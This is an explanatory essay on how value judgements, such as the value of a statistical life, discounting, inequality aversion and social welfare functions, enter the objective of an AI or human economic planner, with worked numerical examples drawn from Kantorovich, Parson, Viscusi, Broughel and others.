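# Value judgements in the objectives of AI economic planners: human lives and external costs

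## What a planning objective is and where value judgements enter it

Economic planning means deciding centrally what an economy produces, from which resources and for whom. In a market economy, buyers and sellers make those decisions. To compare possible plans, a planner needs an objective, which is a statement of what counts as a better outcome and by how much. This is true of both a ministry with paper tables and an artificial intelligence (AI) system with unlimited computing power. The AI system may be very good at finding the plan with the highest score, but someone must first define the score.

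James E. Hanley, a political scientist, illustrated the difficulty in an essay for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market research organisation. The Independent Institute also published it, as *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*. The essay is undated, but it answers a suggestion by the economist Daron Acemoglu, apparently the one in Acemoglu (2023), so it can hardly be older than that. Hanley's example is "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 short story by Isaac Asimov in which computers called the Machines run the world economy. As Deseret News (2026) summarises the story, the Machines have eliminated shortages, waste, famine and unemployment.

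Hanley complains that Asimov skipped over how the Machines would be programmed. He asks how they should value human lives: whether every life should get one standard value or the value should vary with age and potential productivity, and whether it matters how much people enjoy their lives or how much others appreciate them. He also asks how the Machines should judge suburbs, which sell well but which many people think inefficient because large lawns and car culture place burdens on others. Hanley answers that it will depend on the programmer, and that nobody can demonstrate a single objectively correct answer. This is one step in his longer case for markets over planning, but both questions need an answer whether or not that case succeeds.

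### The parts of an objective

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find the best plan for a large class of production problems, which economists now call linear programmes. Their formulas only add quantities together and multiply them by fixed numbers. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich 1960), the English translation of his report, introduces the idea with an invented workshop whose product consists of two different parts. In a day a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and an automatic turret lathe 30 or 80. The shop has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. If every machine divides its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the shop finishes 77 products a day. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes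 only the second, and the milling machines divide their time so that the totals match, the same machines finish 86.

The objective function is the formula that gives each possible plan a score, which the planner tries to maximize. In the workshop, the score is the number of finished items. A constraint is a limit that a plan must respect whatever its score. For example, no machine can work more than one day per day, and in a variant of the problem the shop may not use more than a set amount of electricity. The shadow price of a scarce resource is the gain in the objective from having one more unit of it. If fractions of an item count, the best plan for the workshop yields 86⅔ items a day. A fourth turret lathe would raise that to 100 and a fourth milling machine to 93⅓, so the shadow price of a turret lathe is 13⅓ items a day, twice that of a milling machine.

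The objective needs weights when the shop makes more than one product. For two products in quantities z and y, worth a and b roubles each, Kantorovich tells the planner to maximise az + by. Here a and b are weights, the numbers that set how much one component of the objective counts relative to another. If the same seven machines make the two parts for separate sale and each part is worth one rouble, every machine should make the second part. If the first part is worth three roubles instead, every machine should make the first. The change in weights alone raises the shadow price of a turret lathe from 30 roubles a day to 60.

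Kantorovich took a and b as given. His Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), reports that Soviet economists called shadow prices "objectively-determined valuations". The name can mislead, because by his own account the mathematics determines them for a given problem, and the problem includes the weights. He acknowledged that a planner's goal might be unclear or might consist of several goals at once, and that a plan ought to suit consumers as well as save resources, which "complicates the correct choice of objective function". He considered some solutions, such as a compromise between criteria or leaving the consumer side to experts, and judged the problem very far from solved. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the prize, made a related point in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975) about the textbook description of economics as the study of the "best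 use of scarce resources". He observed that every noun and adjective in the phrase needs a further definition, and that the definitions have to vary with the decision.

### A life against output

Suppose that a planner has a fixed budget and two possible uses for it. A safety programme would prevent 10 deaths. An investment would add $60 million of output. The objective function is

score = Y + w × L

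where Y is the added output in millions of dollars, L is the number of deaths prevented, and w is the weight on preventing one death, also in millions of dollars. The safety programme scores 10w and the investment scores 60. With w at 4 the investment wins by 60 to 40, and with w at 9 the safety programme wins by 90 to 60. The plan switches when the weight on a life passes $6 million.

Better data can change the break-even weight. If a closer study found that the programme would prevent 12 deaths, the weight would fall to $5 million. But no study of the programme or the investment can determine w, because w is not a fact about either. Faster computing would let the planner compare a million projects instead of two, each with its own break-even weight, but the planner would still need w to compare them.

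A less demanding test is whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone objects to such changes. But moving from the investment programme to the safety programme saves ten people and costs others $60 million of output, and moving back does the reverse. Neither move is a Pareto improvement, so the test gives the planner no reason to prefer either programme.

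The planner could also choose without writing down w. Its choice would then imply that w is at least $6 million if it spends the money on safety, or at most $6 million if it spends it on the investment. Over many decisions, these implied ranges can contradict each other. If the planner pays $6 million per death prevented here but turns down a road scheme that would prevent deaths at $2 million each, no single value of w makes both decisions right, and dividing the same money differently would save more people. This is a good reason to use the same weight in every decision, but it supports a weight of $3 million as much as one of $30 million.

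Data about people may help set w where data about projects cannot, but using them still requires a value judgement. Researchers can observe, for instance, how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs, and turn that into a dollar figure. Using the figure as w assumes that a planner should value safety as people do when their own money is at stake. Economists who agree on the wage data can still disagree about that assumption.

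Hanley's question about suburbs has a similar structure. An externality is an effect on people who took no part in a choice that isn't reflected in the price paid. Suppose a family values living in a suburb rather than the city at $2,000 a year, after all its costs, and drives 8,000 more miles a year as a result. If each extra mile costs other people more than 25 cents in exhaust, noise and delay, the move is a net loss. Researchers can measure a good deal about exhaust and delay, but measurement can't settle whether a neighbour's dislike of the look of the place should be counted.

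### The knowledge problem and the value problem

Most of the historical argument about planning concerned whether planners could know what people want and what resources can produce. In the socialist calculation debate, as Parson (2020) recounts in *Max*, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued in the early 1920s that planners could not match a competitive market, because the information they would need exists only in the prices that arise when people trade. Oskar Lange replied that planners could use shadow prices instead, adjusting them by trial and error until supply met demand. Friedrich Hayek then argued that even if this worked in theory, the amount of data, its local detail and the speed with which conditions change made it impossible in practice. Lange's final reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made it easy. Hanley, writing for AIER, sides with Hayek and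 argues that a person who pays $2 for a bottle of water on a hot day reveals that the first bottle is worth at least $2 to them, but nobody, including the buyer, yet knows what a second would be worth. Even a planner who knew exactly what every person wanted, and how badly, would still have to make a value judgement about how much one person's wants count against another's.

The formal theory of AI agents contains the same division. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, sets out the standard model, in which an agent moves between states of the world and collects a numerical reward on the way. In simplified form, the value of being in state s is

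V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in that state, P(s, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next given how the agent acts, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Planning" here means that an agent already knows everything about its world and reasons about what to do before acting. Better data improve the estimate of P, but the reward and the discount factor are part of how the task is defined, and for an economic planner someone has to supply them. A designer might have the system infer R from human behaviour, but would still have to choose whose behaviour it learns from and how to interpret it.

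Soviet planning combined technical data and political demands in one calculation. Planners at Gosplan, the state planning agency, spent months balancing production against consumption by hand. Samothrakis likens this to solving x = Ax + d, where x lists the total output of each product, A lists how much of each input a product needs (such as the flour, butter and labour for a cake), and d is final demand. Engineers could fill in A, but political demands fixed some of the other quantities in advance.

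### Parson's "Max"

Edward Parson's thought experiment isolates the value problem more cleanly than the history does because it assumes away the limits on computing. He imagines an AI system, Max, that can optimise any well-specified objective function for an entire economy at effectively no cost. Data remain a difficulty, goods remain scarce, and people still choose what to consume. Parson rejects a Max that dictates every firm's inputs and outputs, since managers would still have private information and their own interests, however good the computation. He prefers a Max that lets markets form prices and then corrects them with Pigouvian taxes or subsidies. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to an activity's external cost, meant to make its price reflect its full cost. A subsidy applies where the effect on others is beneficial.

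Parson thinks this modest Max could conceivably do without a social welfare function, a rule that combines the well-being of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. Max would have to add up harms to many people in common terms, but Parson holds that this requires no explicit comparison of one person's welfare with another's. That seems too generous. If Max adds up what households would pay to be rid of a factory's smoke, $100 from a rich household counts as much as $100 from a poor one, however much the money matters to each. This is a weighting, even if nobody has to write it down. Parson does accept that a more ambitious Max, one that took account of the buyer's and seller's wealth in each transaction, would need an explicit function.

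To write a planning objective, Parson says, the planner must first define and measure each individual's welfare and then aggregate it across individuals. The usual shortcut for measuring welfare is to assume that people's choices reveal what is good for them. Parson considers this a sound default for a liberal state but plainly false in many cases, because people become addicted, fail to save, and regret how they spent their time. He would have Max work from people's considered interests instead. A personal AI assistant would ask each person about their aspirations and past choices and pass on only what Max needs. Someone must then decide which of a person's conflicting wishes are the considered ones, and Parson recognises that this can turn into telling people how to live.

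For the aggregation, Parson proposes a broadly utilitarian sum of individual welfare and suggests that four parameters might come close to specifying it.

1. Inequality aversion sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone who is badly off.
2. A discount rate, or something like it, sets how much outcomes at different times count.
3. Risk aversion governs choices under uncertainty. One plan might be sure to prevent 10 deaths while another has an even chance of preventing 24 or none. The gamble is better on average, by 12 to 10, and a risk-averse planner may still refuse it.
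4. The last parameter weighs material consumption against non-economic contributors to welfare, such as environmental conditions. Parson expects it to be the main control on the total size of the economy.

Numbers so few and so easy to understand, he argues, could be a matter for democratic choice.

The list is useful, but setting all four parameters does not by itself answer Hanley's question about lives. Inequality aversion weights people by how well off they are, not by how old or productive they are. Suppose a woman of twenty and a woman of eighty are equally well off this year. If welfare means welfare this year, they get the same weight. If it means welfare over a whole life, the younger woman has had far less of it and may get more weight. Choosing between these meanings is part of defining individual welfare, which has to be done before Parson's parameters can be applied.

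### Where judgement enters

The planner with $60 million at stake has to make several choices before it can use the formula, and one is whose welfare to count. If four of the ten people the safety programme would save live across a border, and the planner counts only residents, then L is 6 and the break-even weight rises from $6 million to $10 million.

The planner must also choose what to measure. It may count deaths prevented or life-years, a life-year being one year of one person's life. If the ten people saved each have 40 years ahead of them, the programme saves 400 life-years and breaks even at $150,000 per life-year. If they each have 5 years ahead of them, the figure is $1.2 million. The boundary of an externality raises the same kind of question, and Parson's example shows how far it can move. Max could treat the misery that some managers cause their workers as an external cost of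 production and charge the firm for it. But much human behaviour makes other people unhappy, and the same reasoning would let a planner tax people for being grumpy, looking strange or following an unpopular religion. The discomfort they cause their neighbours may be real and measurable, so the case for leaving it out has to rest on a view about which discomforts give anyone a claim.

The period matters at least as much. Koopmans worked on how a country should divide its income between consumption and investment, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1975) noted that this involves judgements about how welfare is distributed between generations. Suppose the $60 million arrives now and the safety programme prevents its ten deaths fifty years from now. If each year counts for 99 per cent of the year before, the break-even weight is about $9.9 million per life. At 95 per cent it is about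 $78 million, and a planner that discounted this heavily would approve few safety programmes with distant benefits.

The formula Y + wL also gives every dollar of output a weight of one, whoever receives it. A planner who thinks a dollar to a poor family should count double, and who expects the whole $60 million to go to poor families, will value the investment at $120 million and prefer safety only if the weight on a life is above $12 million.

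Finally, the planner can take something out of the score and make it a constraint. Parson gives Max this option for environmental harm. A political process, or Max's own analysis with a specified degree of caution, sets a ceiling on a pollutant, and Max then looks for the cheapest way to stay under it. In the life-saving example, suppose the budget is divisible, so that each death prevented costs $6 million of output, and a rule requires the planner to prevent at least seven deaths. The rule costs $42 million. Relaxing it by one death would free $6 million, which is its shadow price. An economist may take this as proof that the rule-maker has put a value on life, at least $6 million for the seventh person and less for the eighth. A defender of the rule who thinks those seven people have a right to protection can accept these figures but deny that they measure what a life is worth, and see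 the $6 million as the cost of respecting the right in one more case.

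## The view that people's own willingness to pay should set the values

People already trade money against small risks to their lives when they pay extra for a safer car or take a dangerous job because it pays better. A planner could use these trade-offs instead of deciding for itself what preventing a death is worth. The weight w would then come from people's willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to obtain something.

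The American economist Thomas Schelling made this case in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, recounts that Schelling thought the worth of a human life too "awesome" a question for an economist. He asked instead what lowering the probability of death is worth, and to whom, and answered "to the people who may die". He argued that an economist could not put an objective value on cola or Novocain either if nobody sold them and nobody had asked people about them.

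The moral appeal of this view is that it respects people's own judgement of their interests. If a planner spends $200 of someone's money on a risk reduction that the person values at $100, it leaves them worse off by their own judgement. If it refuses to spend $50 of their money on the same reduction, it denies them something they would have bought. Ignoring the $100 figure when it is known requires some reason to think the planner can judge the person's interests better than they can.

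W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, played a large part in estimating people's willingness to pay. According to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, he and others pioneered the wage studies that US agencies have relied on for decades, under presidents of both parties.

### From lives to risks

Before Schelling, economists mostly used the human-capital method, which values a life at the present value of what the person would earn or produce. Many of them disliked it because it gave no value to a retired person or to a homemaker's unpaid work, and because it ignored what people thought their own lives were worth.

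The US Air Force had earlier objected when a study of bombers gave no weight to the lives of their crews. In a 1963 dissertation, Schelling's student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, used the Air Force's own spending to infer how much it valued a pilot's life. It expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection capsule for one of its planes, and Carlson assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year. Allowing for overruns and upkeep, he put the minimum value at between $1.17 million and $9.0 million per life, depending on the assumptions.

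Carlson also looked at what risks pilots accepted for themselves. For $2,280 in extra pay, a pilot accepted an added risk of death of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000 a year. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Carlson did not make this calculation. Banzhaf's explanation is that the Air Force was deciding about a number of deaths, whereas each pilot was deciding only about a risk.

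Schelling joined the two perspectives. He was writing about public investments, which save some number of lives, but he proposed to value them by what each person would pay for their own small share of the safety. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay up to $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum that people together would pay for small risk reductions that prevent one death on average. In general,

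VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Nobody in the example has agreed to die for $10 million. Most of the 100,000 people could not raise that much to save their own lives, and most would not accept it in exchange for certain death. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron thinks the term "value of a statistical life" is so misleading that economists should drop it and speak of a "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks".

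James Broughel, an economist who rejects the VSL, considers the distinction between lives and risks semantic. In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, he points out that when a government expects a rule to save two people, it multiplies the VSL by two, which gives the same sum as adding up what two million people would each pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk. His arithmetic is right, and a planner that turns down a $12 million programme to save one life because the VSL is $10 million does leave someone to die. But Schelling's claim is about whose point of view the planner should take, and the arithmetic cannot refute that.

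### How economists estimate it

Most estimates come from wages. Researchers compare workers with similar education, experience and working conditions, and estimate how much extra pay goes with extra risk of death. Suppose one job kills 4 in 100,000 workers a year and an otherwise similar job kills 14. If the second pays $1,000 a year more, its holders receive $1,000 for an added risk of 1 in 10,000, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Researchers can also estimate the VSL from what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets.

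Surveys are the main alternative to wage data. The researcher describes a risk and a way to reduce it, and asks people what they would pay. Surveys can include retired people and cover diseases for which there are no useful wage data. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and small probabilities are hard to think about. A respondent who offers $100 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, and also $100 for a reduction of 2 in 100,000, has implied a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million in the first answer and $5 million in the second.

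Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, would use surveys only where labour markets offer no comparable risk, as with cancer. The comments concern the instructions that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's staff, gives agencies for weighing costs and benefits. His main complaint about surveys of deadly risks is selective publication, where some results are more likely to be published than others. Wage studies have had the same problem, and those that used older data on workplace deaths may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 per cent, so a published $10 million would be less than $6 million after correction. He trusts studies based on a newer official census of fatal injuries at work, and as far as he knew in 2023, only the Department of Transportation relied on them exclusively.

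The literature is large; a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cited in Hubbell and Krupnick's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* (2026), covered 277 studies from 49 countries. A Consumer Product Safety Commission notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives a US median of about $7 million, from an older review by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy.

Official figures are higher, partly because agencies update them for inflation and rising incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* reports that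 the EPA used about $11.7 million until January 2026, when it stopped pricing the health effects of two major air pollutants. The top of OMB's range for all agencies is $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars.

These differences can determine whether a programme passes a cost-benefit test. A programme that prevents deaths at $10 million each passes if the VSL is $11.7 million. If the studies behind that figure overstated the VSL by 70 per cent, the corrected figure would be about $6.9 million, and the programme would fail.

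### The choices inside the number

Even with perfect data, an agency would have to decide whose trade-offs to use. Wage studies observe people who have jobs, typically at an average age of about 40, but agencies apply the results to children, retired people and others outside the sample. Workers who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their pay premium may understate what everyone else would want. The VSL also varies with age, though US agencies have avoided using a lower value for older people since a public outcry over EPA's "senior death discount" in 2003.

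The agency must also choose between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would have to be paid to accept it. In theory the two amounts should be close for small risks. Viscusi notes that in practice people often demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it, and he cannot reconcile the gap with rational economic behaviour. He thinks agencies should use only willingness to pay. Someone who thinks that people already have a right to clean air could reply that a polluter should have to buy their consent, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

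Income makes the largest difference. Broughel cites a 2017 study by Viscusi and Clayton Masterman that put the average VSL at around $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway. Ethiopians need not care less about staying alive to produce such a gap, because they have far less money to spend on anything. Economists express the relationship as an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. In the research Viscusi lists, most of it on the United States, estimates run from 0.25 to 1.4. If the VSL at average income is $10 million, then for someone with half that income it is

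- $7.1 million with an elasticity of 0.5
- $5 million with an elasticity of 1.0
- $3.8 million with an elasticity of 1.4.

The theory therefore implies a different value for each person, and a low one for the poor. US agencies nevertheless apply one average to everyone. Broughel thinks they do this partly to save work and partly to avoid assigning different values to different groups. Viscusi defends the single figure because it treats all lives equally, whatever a person's income, race or age. This principle is attractive, but it does not come from anyone's willingness to pay. As Broughel observes, an average does not reflect each person's own preferences, so it loses what was supposed to be the method's chief advantage.

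The agencies do adjust for income differences between years and between countries, but not between Americans in the same year. The Department of Transportation raises its figure as real incomes grow, which together with inflation has taken it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million now. Viscusi notes that EPA, in a 2022 analysis of climate damage, used the US figure for American deaths and an income-adjusted one for deaths in other countries. The theory doesn't explain the exception for Americans in the same year, which looks much more like a moral and political commitment to treat fellow citizens alike.

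For example, a rich town and a poor town might each have 100,000 residents. To cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, residents of the rich town would pay $150 each and residents of the poor town $50 each, so the VSLs are $15 million and $5 million. An air-cleaning system that achieves this costs $8 million a year in either town. The residents' own valuations justify the system only in the rich town, while the average VSL of $10 million would justify it in both.

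Whether this helps the poor town depends on who pays. If national taxpayers do, each resident gains something they value at $50. Viscusi regards this as substantial redistribution that critics of the method overlook. He cites a calculation, assuming an elasticity of 1.0, in which the average VSL is 1.9 times the VSL of workers at the tenth percentile of income. But if the town pays, each resident spends $80 on something they value at $50. Broughel warns of this harm when a rule targets low-income people and they bear much of the cost. Even with outside money, the residents would prefer $80 each in cash to the cleaner air.

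### The compensation test

A planner that approved only Pareto improvements would approve very few public projects. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker requirement, now known as the compensation test. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never do so. A planner applies this test when it checks whether everyone's total willingness to pay exceeds the cost.

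Suppose an incinerator in the rich town raises the yearly risk of death there by 1 in 100,000, which causes one death a year on average. A planner considers moving it to the poor town, where it would have the same effect. The rich town values the move at $15 million a year, while the poor town's residents would pay $5 million a year to avoid it. The winners could repay the losers three times over, so the plan passes unless moving the incinerator is very expensive.

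If the rich town actually pays, the move may be a good deal for both towns. At $7 million a year, each resident of the poor town gets $70 for a risk they would have paid $50 to avoid. Without the payment, the poor town gets the incinerator and no compensation, yet the result of the compensation test is the same.

The $10 million net gain comes entirely from the difference in incomes. If the towns were equally rich and every resident would pay $100, moving the incinerator would gain nothing. The dollar total gives richer people more influence, as it does when Parson's Max adds up what households would pay to be rid of smoke, and this is a judgement about distribution. Using a single average VSL would also remove the gain, and so the reason to move the incinerator, but only by overruling the residents' own valuations.

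Defenders of the test answer that the government can correct the distribution of income through taxes and benefits, which do so more directly than air-quality rules and incinerators. They add that, over many projects, the same people will gain from some and lose from others. Viscusi therefore wants the cost-benefit test to take the current distribution of income as given and to measure efficiency. He would have agencies report which income groups gain and lose, but he opposes giving more weight to a poorer household's dollars, because he thinks such weights are arbitrary and sees no consensus behind them.

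For a regulator of one industry this is a reasonable division of labour, because a legislature decides on taxes. A planner of a whole economy cannot defend itself this way as easily, because it decides or strongly influences incomes and so would be measuring a willingness to pay that its own earlier plans had shaped. If it raised incomes in the poor town, the incinerator would look less attractive there, even though the danger to each resident was the same. The planner has to judge what distribution of income is acceptable before it can use the dollar totals as guidance.

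### From what people would pay to what a planner should count

Workers' choices reveal their values only if they know the risks. Suppose a job carries an added risk of 10 in 100,000, but a worker believes it is 5 in 100,000 and accepts $500 for it. A researcher who divides the pay by the true risk gets a VSL of $5 million, but dividing by the risk the worker believed he was taking gives $10 million. If the worker had overestimated the risk, the researcher's estimate would be too high. Better information would help future workers choose, but it would not correct the wage data already collected. The method also requires employers to compete for workers. If the planner sets wages, the extra pay for dangerous work reflects only what the planner decided to pay.

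Broughel objects with the case of a billionaire with no heirs who is close to death and would spend his whole fortune on a few more hours. If willingness to pay is the guide, Broughel argues, the government should be prepared to spend billions on him too, although the same money could save hundreds of other people for much longer. OMB's guidance avoids the case by limiting the VSL to small changes in risk for people nobody can identify. The case is a problem for the compensation test, which has no such limit. If treatment costs the public $900 million and he values it at $1 billion, he could repay everyone and still gain, so the spending passes even if he repays nothing. Making him pay would answer the complaint about fairness, but not Broughel's other point that the doctors and equipment would do more good elsewhere.

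People also pay more to rescue a known person, such as a child who has fallen down a well, than to prevent the death of someone they can't identify. A planner that copied people's preferences would do the same, while one that used a single value of a statistical life (VSL) throughout would overrule them. Overruling them might be right, because a rescue that costs ten times as much per life as prevention leaves other people unprotected. Either way, somebody has to decide which preferences should count.

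The decision to let people's own willingness to pay set the values is hard to derive from wage data. Broughel quotes the economist Michael Jones-Lee and his co-authors, who defend willingness to pay on the principle that social decisions should reflect the preferences of those affected, as far as possible. Many people accept the principle, but some of Schelling's predecessors applied it differently. Banzhaf writes that in the 1950s and 1960s, one group of economists thought consumers' own valuations should govern public safety, while another thought political representatives should make the trade-off and economists should then work with it. The same person can buy a cheaper, less safe car and vote for stricter safety standards, and the purchase doesn't show that the vote was a mistake. Schelling wrote only that the people at risk "should have something to say", which is a weaker claim than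 that their spending should set the values.

### Pricing as a voice for safety

Some critics object to pricing lives at all. Banzhaf cites the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who argues that the public is entitled to reject the practice as demeaning. According to Banzhaf, Viscusi replies that a price makes health and long life count in decisions that would otherwise neglect them. Viscusi began his career criticising official studies of dams and other water projects, which were biased towards construction partly because they left out ecological damage that was hard to express in dollars.

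A recent EPA decision tests this reply. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes how the agency announced in January 2026 that it would no longer put a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. It continued to count the cost to companies in dollars. A spokesperson told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that not monetizing a health effect "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it. This is correct in principle, since officials can use their judgement to weigh a number of deaths against a sum of money. But experts interviewed for Mother Jones' *In the eyes of Trump's EPA, human health is now literally worthless* (2026) expect the change to make weaker rules more likely in practice. Hubbell and Krupnick agree, and add that EPA's analysis spent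 only six lines on the uncertainty of the costs.

The long argument over whether the VSL is $7 million or $14 million hardly matters for EPA's 2024 standard on fine particles, but giving deaths no price at all could matter a great deal. EPA earlier estimated that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits, with as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. These figures imply a cost of roughly $600 million. Even if the standard did nothing except prevent those deaths, it would break even at about $135,000 per death. If EPA had overestimated the deaths tenfold, the break-even value would still be only about $1.3 million.

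Viscusi's reply is a persuasive argument for having some price, but any reasonable price would make safety count, including one picked by a legislature. Broughel also wants regulators to count prevented deaths in dollars, and he would base the amount on each person's productive financial contribution over time, which is close to the human-capital method that Schelling's generation gave up.

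## The view that a planner should maximise an explicit measure of social welfare

A planner that adds up what people would pay already weighs one person's interests against another's, but it gives no reasons for the weights. Welfarists hold that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off each person is in it. Since choosing a plan means ranking it above the others, they conclude that the planner should state its ranking as a social welfare function and justify it.

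Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, put the planner's problem in a general form:

maximise W(U(d)) over every d in S

Here d is a way of distributing resources, and S is the set of distributions that the constraints allow. U lists each person's utility under d, a number for how well off they are, and W turns the list into one score. Writing U and W separately distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about U, for example about how much a mortgage helps a particular family. Even if they agree on U, they may disagree about W, for example about whether the bank should favour a poorer family that is slightly more likely to default.

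A planner with no stated measure of social welfare still uses one implicitly. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, give the example of a school that uses a prediction program to choose students for extra help before an exam. If the school picks the students for whom help is most likely to turn a fail into a pass, it maximises the number of passes. It then gives every pass equal weight, regardless of which students benefit or how much passing is worth to them, and may not have noticed that it chose those weights.

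### From Bergson to Adler

The American economist Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Neither thought that economics could determine which function was correct. Samuelson wrote that the function might express the ethical beliefs of a benevolent despot, a complete egoist or a misanthrope, and he saw the economist's job as working out what followed from those beliefs. Economists usually required only that the function's value rise with every Pareto improvement, which leaves open nearly every question a planner faces.

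Later writers tried to narrow the choice. In 1955 John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, argued that a rational planner has to use a weighted sum of individual utilities. The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed that governments evaluate policy with a social welfare function instead of adding up willingness to pay, in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) and *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). He favours prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

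### Three functions and one table

If uᵢ is the well-being of person i, the main candidates are

- the utilitarian sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- the prioritarian sum, W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g is concave, meaning that it rises with well-being but ever more slowly
- maximin, W = the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

Suppose an economy has three people and a planner can choose between three plans. The table gives each person's income under each plan, in thousands of dollars. For the moment, income stands in for well-being, and g is the square root.

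| Plan | Ann | Bo | Cal | Utilitarian sum | Prioritarian sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 36 | 144 | 189 | 21 | 9 |
| B | 25 | 49 | 100 | 174 | 22 | 25 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 49 | 121 | 19 | 36 |

The utilitarian sum favours plan A, the prioritarian sum plan B and maximin plan C. Nothing about the economy differs between the columns.

Maximin is the most demanding of the three. Moving from A to C raises Ann's income by $27,000 and costs the group $68,000, more than a third of its total. Maximin would still rank C above A if Ann gained only one dollar. The economist Charles Manski observes in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that maximising the minimum protects people against extreme deprivation but is insensitive to the distribution above that minimum.

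A prioritarian has to decide how sharply g curves. The prioritarian sum is also highest for C if g is −1/u² instead of the square root, but highest for A if g is nearly straight. Prioritarianism therefore covers a range of functions, and the "inequality aversion" that Parson wanted to put to a democratic vote is a position on that range.

Income is a poor measure of well-being, because an extra $1,000 does more for Ann than for Cal. If well-being is the square root of income, the utilitarian totals become 21, 22 and 19, and the utilitarian also chooses B. Two planners could therefore choose B for different reasons. One thinks money does less for the rich, which is partly a question of fact. The other thinks a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off, which no study of money's effects can confirm. A prioritarian who believes both would make two adjustments, first when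 converting income to well-being and again when weighting each person's well-being.

### Distributional weights

A national planner cannot score every person's life, but it can adjust the dollars it adds up. A distributional weight is a multiplier that makes a dollar to a poorer person count for more. The standard way to derive one is to suppose that the value of an extra dollar to someone with income y is proportional to y⁻ᵉ. Here e is the percentage by which the value of a dollar falls when income rises by 1 per cent. A dollar to the poorer of two people then counts

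(richer income ÷ poorer income)ᵉ

times as much as a dollar to the richer. For incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 this is 4ᵉ, so the poorer person's dollar counts 4 times as much when e = 1 and 16 times when e = 2. When e = 0 both count the same, which is the unweighted total.

With e = 2, the planner would break even if it took $16 from the person on $80,000 and only $1 reached the person on $20,000, with the other $15 lost in the transfer. With e = 1, it would accept a loss of $3 out of every $4.

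The weights can reverse the decision to move the incinerator. The rich town would pay $15 million a year to be rid of it, and the poor town would pay $5 million a year to avoid it. If willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income, residents of the rich town earn three times as much. With e = 1, a dollar in the poor town counts three times as much as a dollar in the rich town, so the weighted loss equals the gain and the move leaves total welfare unchanged. With e = 1.4, the poor town's weighted loss is about $23 million, and the planner should leave the incinerator where it is.

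However, a planner that combines these weights with a single average VSL will count a death in the poor town as worse than a death in the rich one. The average already removes the effect of income on the valuation, so the weights correct for it a second time. Someone might defend that result, but it should be a deliberate choice.

Economists estimate e from the financial risks people take, how they save, surveys of life satisfaction and how steeply governments tax high incomes. These methods measure slightly different things. Someone's choices between gambles show how they value a dollar in a bad year against a dollar in a good one. Using those choices to compare the value of a dollar to two different people requires a further assumption.

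The size of e can also matter when a planner considers very large gains. The utility a person can get from income has an upper limit only if e is above 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept for the growth that AI might bring if it automated all human labour. With risk aversion they regard as realistic, the planner would spend heavily to reduce the risk and might refuse the technology altogether. They can overturn this result only by letting utility rise without limit.

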